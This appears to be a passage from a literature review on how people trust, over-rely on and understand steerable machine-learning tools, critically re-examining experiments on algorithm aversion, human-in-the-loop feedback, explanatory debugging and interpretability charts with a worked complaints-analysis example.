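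Reports from practice are more worrying, though less systematic. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes clinicians who in 2025 unconditionally trusted a patient model's predictions, which they saw through a visual analysis interface. The team behind the interface knew that some of the predictions were wrong. The example comes from the lead author's own group, and the paper gives no count. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking a language model's answers about food science, cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking charts.

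It is unclear how far this applies to open-ended analysis. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) notes that researchers have not extensively discussed over-reliance in sensemaking tasks, and takes its evidence from AI-assisted design. A researcher can count errors on a dog photograph or a post about fever because each has a right answer, but a grouping of complaints often has none.

### Measuring a mismatch

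Surveys that ask analysts what surprised them miss the mismatches that nobody noticed, so researchers need to compare what analysts believe with what the model did. One way is to ask analysts to predict the result of an update before the tool runs it. *Challenges in Evaluating Interactive Visual Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues, 2020) mentions work that uses people's predictions to gauge how well they are interpreting a model.

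Suppose the complaints analyst is about to remove "rude" from the delivery topic. A researcher asks how many complaints will change topic, and she says none. The tool runs the update and 240 complaints move, a mismatch of 240 between what she expected and what the model did. The researcher then shows her the new display and asks how many she thinks moved. If she says about 230, she has discovered the mismatch, and this discovery is an automation surprise. If she still says none, she has not noticed the mismatch.

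The second question compares the change the analyst perceives with the computed change, and researchers can also ask it about particular topics. If five of nine untouched topics changed and she names two, only one of them correctly, she has missed four changes and imagined one. Some of the updates should be reruns without any edit, to show how often she blames her own edits for random variation. Crisan and Correll's impact score could serve as the measure of computed change, although a count of moved documents would be easier for her to estimate.

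Researchers can plant errors to test whether people catch mistakes in ordinary use. Narechania and colleagues planted three irrelevant suggestions among ten. In a steerable tool, a researcher could make one update do nothing, as Iuzzolino and colleagues did for the whole experiment, or move 50 complaints into an unrelated topic. To interpret how often people report a problem, the researcher also needs to know how often they report one after a clean update. *Engaging with AI* (2025) assesses reliance in a similar way, by comparing how often people follow an AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who accepts 90% of its suggestions in both cases is not telling good suggestions from bad ones.

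Each method has a drawback. People who have to predict an update will probably watch it more closely, so researchers should ask for predictions on only some of the edits. A planted error that is too obvious makes people look more vigilant than they are. Predictions also become harder to score as a session goes on. Boukhelifa and colleagues point out that it is hard to prescribe how a person's mental model should develop when the machine-learning model keeps changing too.

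### What trust questionnaires miss

Ha and colleagues measured trust in the tool, AVA, with one statement, "I trusted AVA throughout the investigation", and 71% of participants agreed or strongly agreed. Their answers were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the suggestions (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). In the earlier experiment, the nine people who ignored the suggestions rated their trust at 3.3 out of 5 and the others at 4.2, although the suggestions were about equally good for both groups. The ratings reflect something about the people, but are very little help in judging whether they were right to trust the tool.

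Trust ratings also don't reliably predict what people will do. In the later experiment, people with the hard task trusted the suggestions slightly less than those with the easy task, but used them more. Within each task, people who trusted the tool more tended to use more suggestions, but the correlations were weak (0.31 and 0.25).

Boukhelifa and colleagues argue that tools should foster "appropriate" trust, where people accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) likewise makes appropriate reliance the goal, "not simply greater trust in AI". By that standard, whether a high trust rating is a good result depends on how the tool performed.

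Accuracy scores don't reveal these mismatches. Boukhelifa and colleagues complain that most evaluations measure accuracy, trust or confidence without explaining why the person and the model succeeded or failed together. An improvement could come from a better algorithm, the analyst's expertise or the interaction between them. They also cite research in which a more accurate model led to worse joint decisions because the update conflicted with what people expected of the model. An earlier chapter, *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* by Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), recommends both testing the algorithm and observing the people who use it. To detect a mismatch, a study has to record what the model did after each edit and what the analyst thought it did.

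Ottley's plans for future work include a trust scale for visual analytics, which would help researchers compare studies that now use different questions. But the scale would not reveal the mistake of an analyst who believes that a cosmetic edit retrained her model, because she would still answer honestly that she trusts it.

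## Whether steering a model lowers trust in it

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether people trust a model less when they can change its output. In one group of experiments, people accepted an imperfect model more readily if they could adjust its forecasts. In another, people who corrected a model's mistakes trusted it less than people who only pointed them out. The experiments measured different things, though, and part of the conflict comes from using the word "trust" for a belief, an attitude and a behaviour.

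### Belief, attitude and behaviour

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See arrange these in a chain. A person's beliefs about a system, such as how often it is right, shape their trust in it, which is an attitude. Trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention becomes reliance if circumstances allow. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The complaints analyst may trust her tool and still sort 40 complaints by hand because opening the tool would take more effort than it saves. She may also distrust it and use it anyway because her report is due tomorrow.

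People can rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted teaching staff more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They argue that trust ratings do not measure this.

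Perceived accuracy, the belief at the start of the chain, is the easiest part to check, because a researcher can compare it with the real figure. Suppose the complaints tool puts 80% of complaints in the right group. The analyst first guesses 95%, and after an hour of corrections she guesses 82%. Her estimate fell by 13 points, and her error shrank from 15 points to 2. If she had started at 82% and ended at 69%, the same fall would have increased her error from 2 points to 11. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. If a study reports only the fall, readers can't tell whether people's estimates became more or less accurate.

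An overall rating also doesn't show whether an analyst trusts the right results. The tool might be right about 95% of delivery complaints but only 50% of complaints about staff. An analyst who discovers this through steering should keep trusting the results for delivery complaints and check those for staff complaints by hand. Her trust would then have more of what Lee and See call specificity, because it attaches to particular functions of the system, but her rating of "I trust this tool" may well go down.

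Researchers often ignore these distinctions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that many studies still record trust as a single overall rating, which cannot show on its own whether trust is calibrated. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions.

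### People accept a forecast they can adjust

The best-known evidence that control helps is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016). Algorithm aversion is their name for people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own.

In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to $5. Participants learned that a statistical model had an average error of 17.5 percentiles on the same task. Most then had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine the bonus. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could shift every forecast by up to 10 percentiles and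 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20.

The second study gave 816 people online different amounts of control over the model's forecasts. Of those who could not change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could shift them by 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. A shift of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an error of 17.5 percentiles, so people can't have chosen the model because they expected to correct its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care much less about how much they get.

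All these percentages describe what participants did. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were in the model, and found no differences they considered interesting between the groups. In the first study, the option to adjust more than doubled participants' use of the model without a comparable change in their stated confidence in it.

The third study comes closer to measuring trust. For a first round of ten forecasts, 818 people either had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied with the procedure. After learning how large their errors had been, they were also more confident in the model relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of the others. But the others had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't learned how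 large their own errors would have been. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to that group's preference for its own judgement.

The effect on acceptance has held up in a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Of those who had to take the model's predictions as they were, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could change its predictions by up to 50 bicycles. The study was preregistered and had 280 participants across all its conditions.

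Accepting the model was sensible in these tasks. In the second round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for people who used the model unaltered, 17.9 for those who chose to adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and 20.3 for those who chose to adjust it freely. The same willingness to use a bad model would be over-reliance, and the results give no evidence that a small amount of control helps people tell good models from bad ones. In an online experiment in the same paper, the option to adjust forecasts increased the share of people who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about as large an increase as for the algorithm's (from 46% to 69%). People seem to like being able to adjust forecasts, whether a person or an algorithm made them.

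If people accept a model as readily when they can adjust its output by 2 percentiles as when they can adjust it by 10, there is a risk that they will also accept an analysis tool whose controls do almost nothing, such as a button that removes a word from the display without changing the model.

These experiments also differ from steering, because participants changed individual forecasts and not the model that produced them. In the first two studies and the bicycle study, participants made their choice before they had worked with the model. The experiments therefore show that offering people control gets them to start using a model, but they provide much less evidence of how people regard a model after correcting it for an afternoon.

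### People who correct errors rate the system lower

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied how correcting a model affects people's trust in it. A human-in-the-loop system asks people for feedback and uses it to change the model. Psychologists had found that team members trust a leader more if the leader considers their input and less if the leader ignores it. Honeycutt and colleagues similarly expected trust to rise when a system improved after feedback and fall when it did not.

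The researchers recruited 153 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person reviewed 90 photographs, in three rounds of 30, with boxes marking human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes but presented them as the work of an AI system. In 18 photographs they had introduced an error, either by missing a face or by boxing something else. For some participants accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the rounds, for others it fell in the same steps, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

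About half of the participants corrected the system's mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. They were told that the system would update itself from their corrections between rounds, and they waited 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did so. The others only marked the system's boxes on each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

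People who corrected the system gave lower estimates of its accuracy and lower trust ratings. Correcting accounted for about 3.5% of the variation in the estimates and 5% of the variation in trust, which are modest effects. Neither effect depended on whether the system had improved. Participants noticed when it improved and said so when the researchers asked about change, but those who had corrected it still trusted it less, contrary to the prediction from human teams.

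The trust measure was the average agreement with three statements: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow what it does. The third is about understanding, but the first two are mostly beliefs about performance, so it is not surprising that the rating moved with estimated accuracy. Participants did not have to depend on the face detector for anything, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

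It also leaves open whether the lower ratings were a mistake. Honeycutt and colleagues later described these participants as underestimating the system, but their tests compare one group with the other, and a significant difference does not show which group judged the system more accurately.

Finally, one group both did more work on the errors and believed that the system was learning. Either difference could have lowered the ratings.

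### The 2026 experiments

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) set out to separate the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. Their first experiment used the same photographs and kept accuracy at 80% throughout. The 107 participants either corrected the boxes or only marked each photograph as right or wrong. Within each of these groups, some believed the system was updating from their answers and others did not, making four groups in all.

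In the second and third experiments, a simple classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and displayed the five words that had counted most towards its decision. Participants saw three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier was again 80% accurate. One group was told only that they were checking the system's quality. A second group corrected the classifier's decisions, believing that it would learn from the corrections. A third group also changed the list of five words to the ones they thought most relevant. The second experiment had 144 participants from Mechanical Turk, who all saw the passages in the same order. The third had 94 computer science students and varied the order of the rounds.

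| | 2020 study | 2026, Experiment 1 | 2026, Experiment 2 | 2026, Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Material | Faces in photographs | Faces in photographs | Textbook passages | Textbook passages |
| Most demanding feedback | Redrawing boxes | Redrawing boxes | Changing key words | Changing key words |
| Effect on trust | Lower | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
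| Effect on estimated accuracy | Lower | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect on rating of change over time | Not significant | More negative | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trend in estimates when accuracy stayed the same | Not reported separately | Downward | Upward | Upward |

Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in the task with objectively correct answers. Their tests for the first experiment do not support this. They found no significant difference in trust or estimated accuracy between people who corrected boxes and people who only judged them. The accuracy result was borderline, with a reported p-value of .050, though their test statistic corresponds to about .057. The only significant effect of correcting was on a final question about how the system had changed. People who had corrected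 boxes rated the change more negatively, with a p-value just under .05. The abstract's claim is true of the 2020 study, the only one that varied whether the system improved.

The two face-detection studies found effects on different measures. In 2020, correcting affected trust and estimated accuracy but not perceived change, while in 2026 it affected only perceived change. The 2026 effect is weak evidence because it was the only significant result out of three and was close to the threshold. However, the first 2026 experiment was small. If the true effect on trust were as large as the 2020 study suggests, a sample of 107 would miss it roughly one time in three.

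The first experiment is not an independent repetition either, because two of its four groups are participants from 2020. Honeycutt and colleagues reused the data from people who had corrected boxes and believed in the updates, and from people who had done neither, then recruited new participants for the other two combinations. If the 2020 groups were about equal in size, about half of the 107 participants were already part of the original finding. This does not bias the comparison between correcting and judging, since each side contains one old group and one new one. But it makes the lack of a difference in trust harder to reconcile with the original claim, because about half of the data came from the study that had found a difference.

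Believing that the system was learning had no detectable effect on anything measured. This may not settle which of the two factors mattered in 2020, because the belief was weak and a stronger one might have had an effect. When asked whether the system correctly used their feedback, participants who had heard about the updates averaged 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

#### Changes that never happened

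The clearest results of 2026 show that participants' estimates of the system's accuracy changed over time, although its real accuracy stayed the same in every experiment. In the face task, estimates were lower after the third round than after the first, with all groups combined. In both text experiments, estimates rose.

The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimates in Experiment 2 and less than 5% in Experiment 3. Part of the apparent improvement in Experiment 2 may therefore have come from the order of the passages, which Experiment 3 balanced, although the two experiments also had different kinds of participants. Some of the rise remained after the order was balanced, and the students also found the system's key words more relevant by the end.

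Analysts who steer a model want to know whether it is getting better. These participants saw trends in a system that was not changing, whether or not they had given it feedback. An analyst who feels after an hour that her topics have improved has the same kind of evidence. She would get better evidence by setting aside 100 complaints at the start, assigning them to topics by hand, and counting how many the tool gets right before and after her edits.

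### Objective and subjective feedback

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between their experiments to the kind of feedback people gave. A face is either in the box or not, so someone who corrects a box is fixing the system's mistake. Which five words best show that a passage is about history is partly a matter of opinion, so someone who changes the list is bringing the system closer to her own way of thinking, and may enjoy the influence. The same idea could reconcile their results with the studies in which control made people more favourable. They cite work by Parra and Brusilovsky, in which people who could adjust the weights of a paper-recommendation system judged the same recommendations to be more relevant.

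The three experiments give the idea little support. It is still attractive for analysis tools, where much is a matter of judgement. An analyst who merges two topics, for example, usually isn't fixing an error.

There is little evidence for the contrast these explanations are meant to account for. In all three 2026 experiments, the kind of feedback made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy. Correcting boxes had a significant effect only on the final question about change, and the paper reports no such question for the text experiments. The contrast therefore rests either on the 2020 results or on a measure reported for only one of the 2026 experiments.

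The opposite trends over time are better established, but subjective feedback can't explain them by itself. The estimates rose both among people who had changed the key words and among those who believed they were only checking quality, so something about the text task must have raised them in both groups. It may have been the list of key words, which every participant saw and rated. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people gradually changed their own idea of the task to match the system's reasons. If so, the participants' trust rose for an unhealthy reason, because they had become more forgiving of the same number of errors.

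Several other differences between the tasks could also explain the results. The face task had 90 items and the text task 45. A missed face is obvious at a glance, but judging a passage requires reading it. In the face task, the system drew boxes without giving reasons, and people corrected its answer by redrawing them. In the text task, it gave words as reasons for its decision, and people edited those words. The text task was also not especially subjective, since every passage came from one of two kinds of textbook and only the choice of words left room for opinion. Honeycutt and colleagues say that they did not control subjectivity directly and that the presence of an explanation may have contributed.

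A fair test of the explanation would vary only whether the corrections are matters of fact. Two groups could correct the same 100 complaints in the same tool, with the same number of changes to make. One group would correct the name of the parcel company, which is a matter of fact, and the other would correct the main grievance, which is often a matter of judgment. If only the first group came to think less of the tool, the result would support the explanation.

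### The memorable-error hypothesis

In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues proposed that corrections make errors easier to remember, which would explain why correcting a model's mistake lowers someone's opinion of it more than spotting the mistake does. Participants only had to confirm the boxes when they agreed with them, but had to delete or draw a box when they disagreed. They therefore spent more time and effort on the 18 photographs the model got wrong than on the 72 it got right, and may have remembered mainly the wrong ones when they estimated its accuracy.

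The hypothesis fits two findings. In 2020, ratings were lower whether or not the system improved, as one would expect if the work of correcting it was responsible. In 2026, it made no difference whether people believed the system was learning. Research on automation also supports the general idea that errors weigh more than successes. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that a fault-diagnosis aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a tendency to underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because people expect a machine to be flawless and react strongly when it is not.

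Everyone in the face experiments saw the same errors, so a general sensitivity to errors would lower ratings both from participants who made corrections and from those who only judged. This sensitivity could explain the downward trend across all participants in the 2026 study, but not a gap between the two groups. A gap would require the extra work of correcting to leave a stronger memory of the errors, and neither study tested memory.

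The text experiments are also a difficulty for the hypothesis. Honeycutt and colleagues recognised that the same bias could appear there, but expected that editing the words might offset it. They found no difference between the groups, which could mean either that two opposing effects balanced exactly or that there was no effect. Estimates also rose over time, although one passage in five was wrong. If errors always accumulate in memory, the estimates should have fallen, as they did with the faces. The hypothesis needs at least one further condition, perhaps that the errors are obvious.

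Two other explanations fit the 2020 results about as well. One, which Honeycutt and colleagues mention, is that people found drawing boxes a nuisance and rated the system lower for it. The other is that people who have to correct boxes look at them more carefully. The studies kept anyone who recognised at least 75% of the errors, so a participant could miss four of the 18 and still be included. That participant would think the system was right on 76 of the 90 photographs, or about 84%, when the true figure was 80%. If participants who only judged the boxes missed more errors than those who corrected them, the lower estimates from the second group were closer to the truth.

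Experiments could distinguish these explanations because each implies a different result. If memory is responsible, people who have corrected boxes should later recognise more of the photographs the model got wrong, and those who recognise the most should give the lowest estimates of its accuracy. If the imbalance of effort is responsible, the effect should disappear when people have to do as much work on correct items, for instance by tracing the outline of every box they accept. If closer attention is responsible, correcting boxes should bring people's estimates closer to the model's true accuracy.

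An analyst's choice of what to correct is another source of bias, which these experiments excluded by showing everyone the same photographs. She looks where the tool makes more mistakes. Suppose it is right about 80% of all complaints but only 55% of those in the group that mixes refunds with rude staff. If she spends a morning reading 100 complaints from that group, she will find about 45 mistakes. An estimate of the tool's accuracy based on that morning would be far too low for the whole collection, even if she remembered every case perfectly. Iuzzolino and colleagues' dog-breed experiment is consistent with this, since the people who had trained the classifier on its least confident cases trusted it least afterwards.

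### Whether involvement builds trust

Endert and colleagues take the opposite view to the 2020 study. They argue that an interactive visualization generates trust because the analyst sees the data, helps drive the analysis through choices that shape each later view, and develops her mental model along with the visualization.

They offer this as reasoning and cite no experiment for it. Dietvorst and colleagues' third study gives it some support, since people who contributed to the forecasts thought better of the model relative to themselves. The topic-model studies are at least compatible with it, because they found no general distrust among people who steered, but they had no comparison group that could not steer.

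Endert and colleagues also warn that a result that seems trustworthy intuitively can arouse suspicion at a higher cognitive level and call for statistical confirmation. This caveat deserves more attention than the claim, because involvement is a poor reason for trust. Helping to draw a map does not make it more accurate, and an analyst whose edits have gone wrong may trust the map more, when she should trust it less, because she helped to draw it.

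The face and text experiments are a poor guide to whether involvement has this effect, because their participants were barely involved. The updates were fake, so nobody could see a correction take effect or be surprised by a side effect. Feedback was compulsory, and participants reviewed one output after another, in sessions averaging 11 to 24 minutes, with no question of their own to answer. An analyst decides when to steer, watches the model respond, and has a use for the result. Each of these differences could raise her trust if the model does what she wants, or lower it if it does not. Honeycutt and colleagues mention earlier research in which people became more frustrated with a system that seemed to ignore their feedback than with one that took none.

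In studies where steering really updates the model, people may prefer the steerable version only because the model has improved. To separate the effect of steering from that of improvement, a researcher could give one group of analysts a steerable tool and record every state of the model. Each analyst in a second group would see the same sequence of models as a partner in the first, but would have no control over it. Any difference in trust between the groups would then come from the steering itself. Both groups would also estimate the accuracy of several topics, and comparing their estimates with a sample sorted by hand would show whether steering brought analysts' trust closer to the model's actual accuracy.

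Endert and colleagues recommend putting statistical checks in the same display as the data, where the analyst can connect them with what she already knows. They expect this to have an "unquestionable positive effect on trust". It may well help her trust the right things, but some checks will show that a group she has carefully built has little support in the complaints, and her trust in that group should then fall.

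## What explanations do to the analyst's understanding

Many tools explain their output, for example by highlighting the words that led a model to file a complaint under "refunds". An explanation ought to improve the analyst's mental model of the tool, so that what the tool does matches what the analyst expects more often. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) similarly describes interpretability as an alignment between a person's mental model of a system and the system's behaviour.

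Understanding a model involves more than one ability. Data scientists who tried the visual analytics system *Gamut* had several reasons for wanting to interpret a model. An analyst who steers a model may want to predict what it will do with the next complaint, explain why it produced the output on the screen, or know which change would correct a mistake.

Predicting a tool's errors, explaining them and correcting them are separate abilities, and the analyst can have one without the others. Qu, Arguello and Wang mention product reviews in which the word "problems" is evidence of a positive opinion. Suppose the complaints tool has learned the same pattern and files "Three problems with one parcel" under praise. After a few such cases, the analyst can predict that the next message with "problems" will probably go there too, but she can't explain why. If the tool then highlights "problems" as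 the word that counted most, she can explain the error but may still not know what to change. Deleting the word may remove a useful clue, because the pattern probably comes from satisfied customers who wrote "no problems". It would be better to make the tool treat "no problems" as a single term, but the highlighting doesn't show this. She might also correct the error by labeling 50 more messages, without ever learning its cause.

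### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested a method that joins explanation to correction. In explanatory debugging, the system explains its predictions, and the person corrects it by editing the explanation. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. One round goes like this:

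1. The tool predicts a folder for each message and shows how confident it is.
2. When the person opens a message, the tool shows the words that counted. A larger word is stronger evidence, and its colour shows for which folder. A bar chart gives the size of each folder, because the classifier also favours the larger one.
3. The person edits a chart of all the words the classifier uses. She can add a word, remove one, or drag its bar up or down for either folder. While she types a new word, the tool shows how many messages contain it.
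4. The tool recomputes its predictions. Arrows mark the numbers that rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages that changed folder.
5. She keeps the edit or undoes it, and she can go back as many steps as she likes.

The classifier is a simple one called multinomial naive Bayes. It estimates the probability of word *n* in folder *c* as

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

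Here *F* is how often the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages. The number *p*, usually 1, prevents a word that never occurs there from having a probability of zero. Dragging a bar up increases *p*, which works like the informed prior that pushed "drone" up the topic list.

Suppose the complaints tool has two equally large folders, delivery and refunds, and uses ten words. These words occur 90 times in total in each folder, so with every *p* at 1 the denominator is 90 + 10 = 100. A message contains "doorstep", which occurs three times under delivery and once under refunds, and "money", which occurs once under delivery and five times under refunds. The classifier multiplies the two words' probabilities for each folder, which gives 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008 for delivery and 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012 for refunds, so the tool picks refunds with 60% confidence.

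The analyst raises *p* for "doorstep" under delivery from 1 to 5. Delivery now gets 8/104 × 2/104 ≈ 0.0015, and the model moves the message there with 55% confidence. Other messages that contain "doorstep" also shift towards delivery. The probability of "money" under delivery drops from 0.020 to 0.019, although she did not adjust it.

Kulesza and colleagues chose this classifier partly because a person can follow the real calculation. They wanted explanations that are true and complete without overwhelming anyone, so EluciDebug starts with only ten words. More complex models need an indirect method. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes one that explains a prediction with features the model itself typically does not use. When the person corrects the explanation, the method generates artificial examples that match the correction and retrains the model on them. *Leveraging explanations in interactive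 machine learning*, by Teso, Alkan and colleagues, surveys such uses of explanations. The indirect method adds a translation step, much like the one from a drag to a set of weights, and that step can distort the analyst's request.

### What the EluciDebug experiment measured

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty used EluciDebug as described. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only label messages.

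Afterwards, participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis that a classifier had supposedly learned from. They predicted how the classifier would sort 12 new messages and explained why. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 out of 24 and the other group 10.4, which Kulesza and colleagues describe as a 52% increase in understanding.

However, the test favoured the EluciDebug group, because its members had a word chart for the swimming and tennis classifier in front of them and the others did not. Nearly all of the group's clear advantage came from "subtle" words, which have no obvious link to a topic but happened to occur in the training messages (6.8 out of 8, compared with 2.8 for the others). A chart of the classifier's words reveals them. The experiment shows that people can read such a chart and reason from it, but not how much of the classifier they would have understood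 without it. Even the EluciDebug group scored only 1.8 out of 8 on the influence of folder size.

The researchers also graded only the reasons people gave for their predictions, since anyone could guess the topic. So they measured whether people could explain what the classifier did, not whether they could predict it.

The classifiers' performance gives some evidence about repair. EluciDebug participants reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for people who only labelled messages. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages filed under a topic that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the classifier found.) Each action by an EluciDebug participant also improved the score about twice as much as an action by someone who only labelled.

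But that comparison restricts the labelling group to ten words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained everyone's classifier on all the words in the labelled messages, the labelling group scored 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87. The labelling group had labelled 182 messages on average, and the EluciDebug group only 47. The word chart seems to have drawn the EluciDebug group away from labelling, and three of its members labelled nothing. An analyst with a few hours and many easy-to-read complaints might do better to label them than to adjust word weights.

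### Explanations without a way to respond

EluciDebug participants had both explanations and word editing, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied explanations and feedback independently. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 predictions, again about hockey and baseball. Some saw the three most influential words highlighted as an explanation. Whether or not they saw explanations, some participants could not respond to the predictions, some confirmed or corrected each one, and some told the model which words should count. The first experiment, with 178 participants, used a weak model that got 15 of the 20 emails right, and the second, with 180, used a strong one that got 18 right.

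The table gives the share of participants who agreed that using the weak model would frustrate them.

| How people could respond | No explanation | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 73% |
| By correcting predictions | 27% | 62% |
| By supplying words | 23% | 48% |

Explanations also lowered trust in the weak model, and the chance to respond raised it. Explanation without a chance to respond gave the worst result, so Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering the two together. But their figures don't show that explanations are especially harmful to people who can't respond. Highlighting raised frustration by 23 percentage points among those people, and by 35 and 25 points in the two groups that could respond. The statistical tests also showed no interaction between explanations and the chance to respond. If the only aim were to keep people content with a weak model,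 the best design would let them correct it but offer no explanations.

That would be a poor aim because the model was wrong about a quarter of the emails, so the lower trust may have been better calibrated. Renner makes a related point about topic models, where openness lets users see whether the model has followed a request. But part of the frustration may have come from the explanation method, which could highlight words that were evidence for the other sport when the model was weak.

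With the strong model, neither explanations nor the chance to respond affected people's frustration. Explanations made people feel they understood the strong model better, but not the weak one. People who had to supply words without seeing an explanation trusted the strong model less than people who neither supplied words nor saw an explanation.

At the end of the weak-model experiment, participants saw an email that the model had misfiled and predicted how it would file the same email now. Among the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% expected it to get the email right, though nothing had happened that could change the model. The share was 63% without explanations and 43% with them. This difference of about six people is in the hoped-for direction but too small to establish that the highlighted words helped. Most people who had given feedback also expected a correction, which was reasonable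 because the researchers had told them that the model would use their feedback, although it never did so during the session.

Explanations barely affected how well people's feedback repaired the models, changing accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers applied everyone's feedback after the study, the words people supplied raised the weak model's accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2% on average, and corrected labels raised it to 83.6%. The small effect of explanations suggests that EluciDebug's efficiency came largely from letting people edit words, and less from explaining the classifier's predictions. However, EluciDebug showed much more than three highlighted words, and it let people watch the effect of each edit.

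### Fixes that work only on the data in view

Watching the effect of each edit has its own risk. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with machine-learning training to improve a model that had learned from 400 film reviews to judge whether a review was positive. The tool showed each person 56 of the model's most informative words, one at a time, with the scores the model would get on another 100 reviews if the word were kept or removed. After each choice, the tool retrained the model before showing the next word.

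By the end, the average F1 score on those 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews not used in the session, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. That drop is small enough to be chance, so the edits probably did no great harm. But a participant who watched the score rise by four points would have believed she had improved the model, even though it did no better on new reviews.

With only 100 reviews, correctly classifying one more changes the score by about a point. A word can therefore look harmful because of one or two odd reviews, and someone who makes 56 decisions has many chances to fit the model to such chance effects. Participants also often departed from the score. The tool rated about 26 of the words as better removed, and participants removed 28, only 14 of which were among those 26. In a companion experiment with made-up scores, 100 online workers also gave more weight to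 their own sense of a word than to the score. Wu and colleagues then simulated various editing strategies with several data sets and learning algorithms, and again found no significant improvement on new text.

People did improve the models in the email experiments, and the amount of training data may explain much of the difference from Wu and colleagues' study. The words people supplied added almost ten points of accuracy to a model trained on 16 emails, but only 1.4 points to one trained on 200. A person who knows that "goalie" means hockey can give a model information that 16 emails may not contain, but there is less to add after several hundred examples. The edits also differed, because Wu and colleagues' participants could only keep or remove words that the model already had. Wu and colleagues limit their claim to choosing words for this kind of task.

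The arrows in a tool like EluciDebug correctly show an analyst what an edit did to the messages on the screen, but to judge whether the edit was an improvement, she still needs to check it against complaints she has set aside.

### Experts who misread the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether specialists get more out of explanations than people sorting an imaginary inbox. They used two popular tools. One builds a generalized additive model, which predicts by adding up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the actual calculation. The other, SHAP, explains other kinds of models after the fact by dividing the credit for each prediction among the features.

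The researchers took census data on who earned more than $50,000 and planted problems in it. For example, they replaced the true age of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. They then watched 11 data scientists from a large technology company answer questions about the data and the model. Only four noticed anything odd about the spike. One of the others was "not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

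The participants were more cautious about repairing the model. When the researchers asked how to improve it using explanations for 20 misclassified people, eight of the 11 recognised that this could not be done well. They could see why the model had misclassified each person, but knew that this did not tell them what to change.

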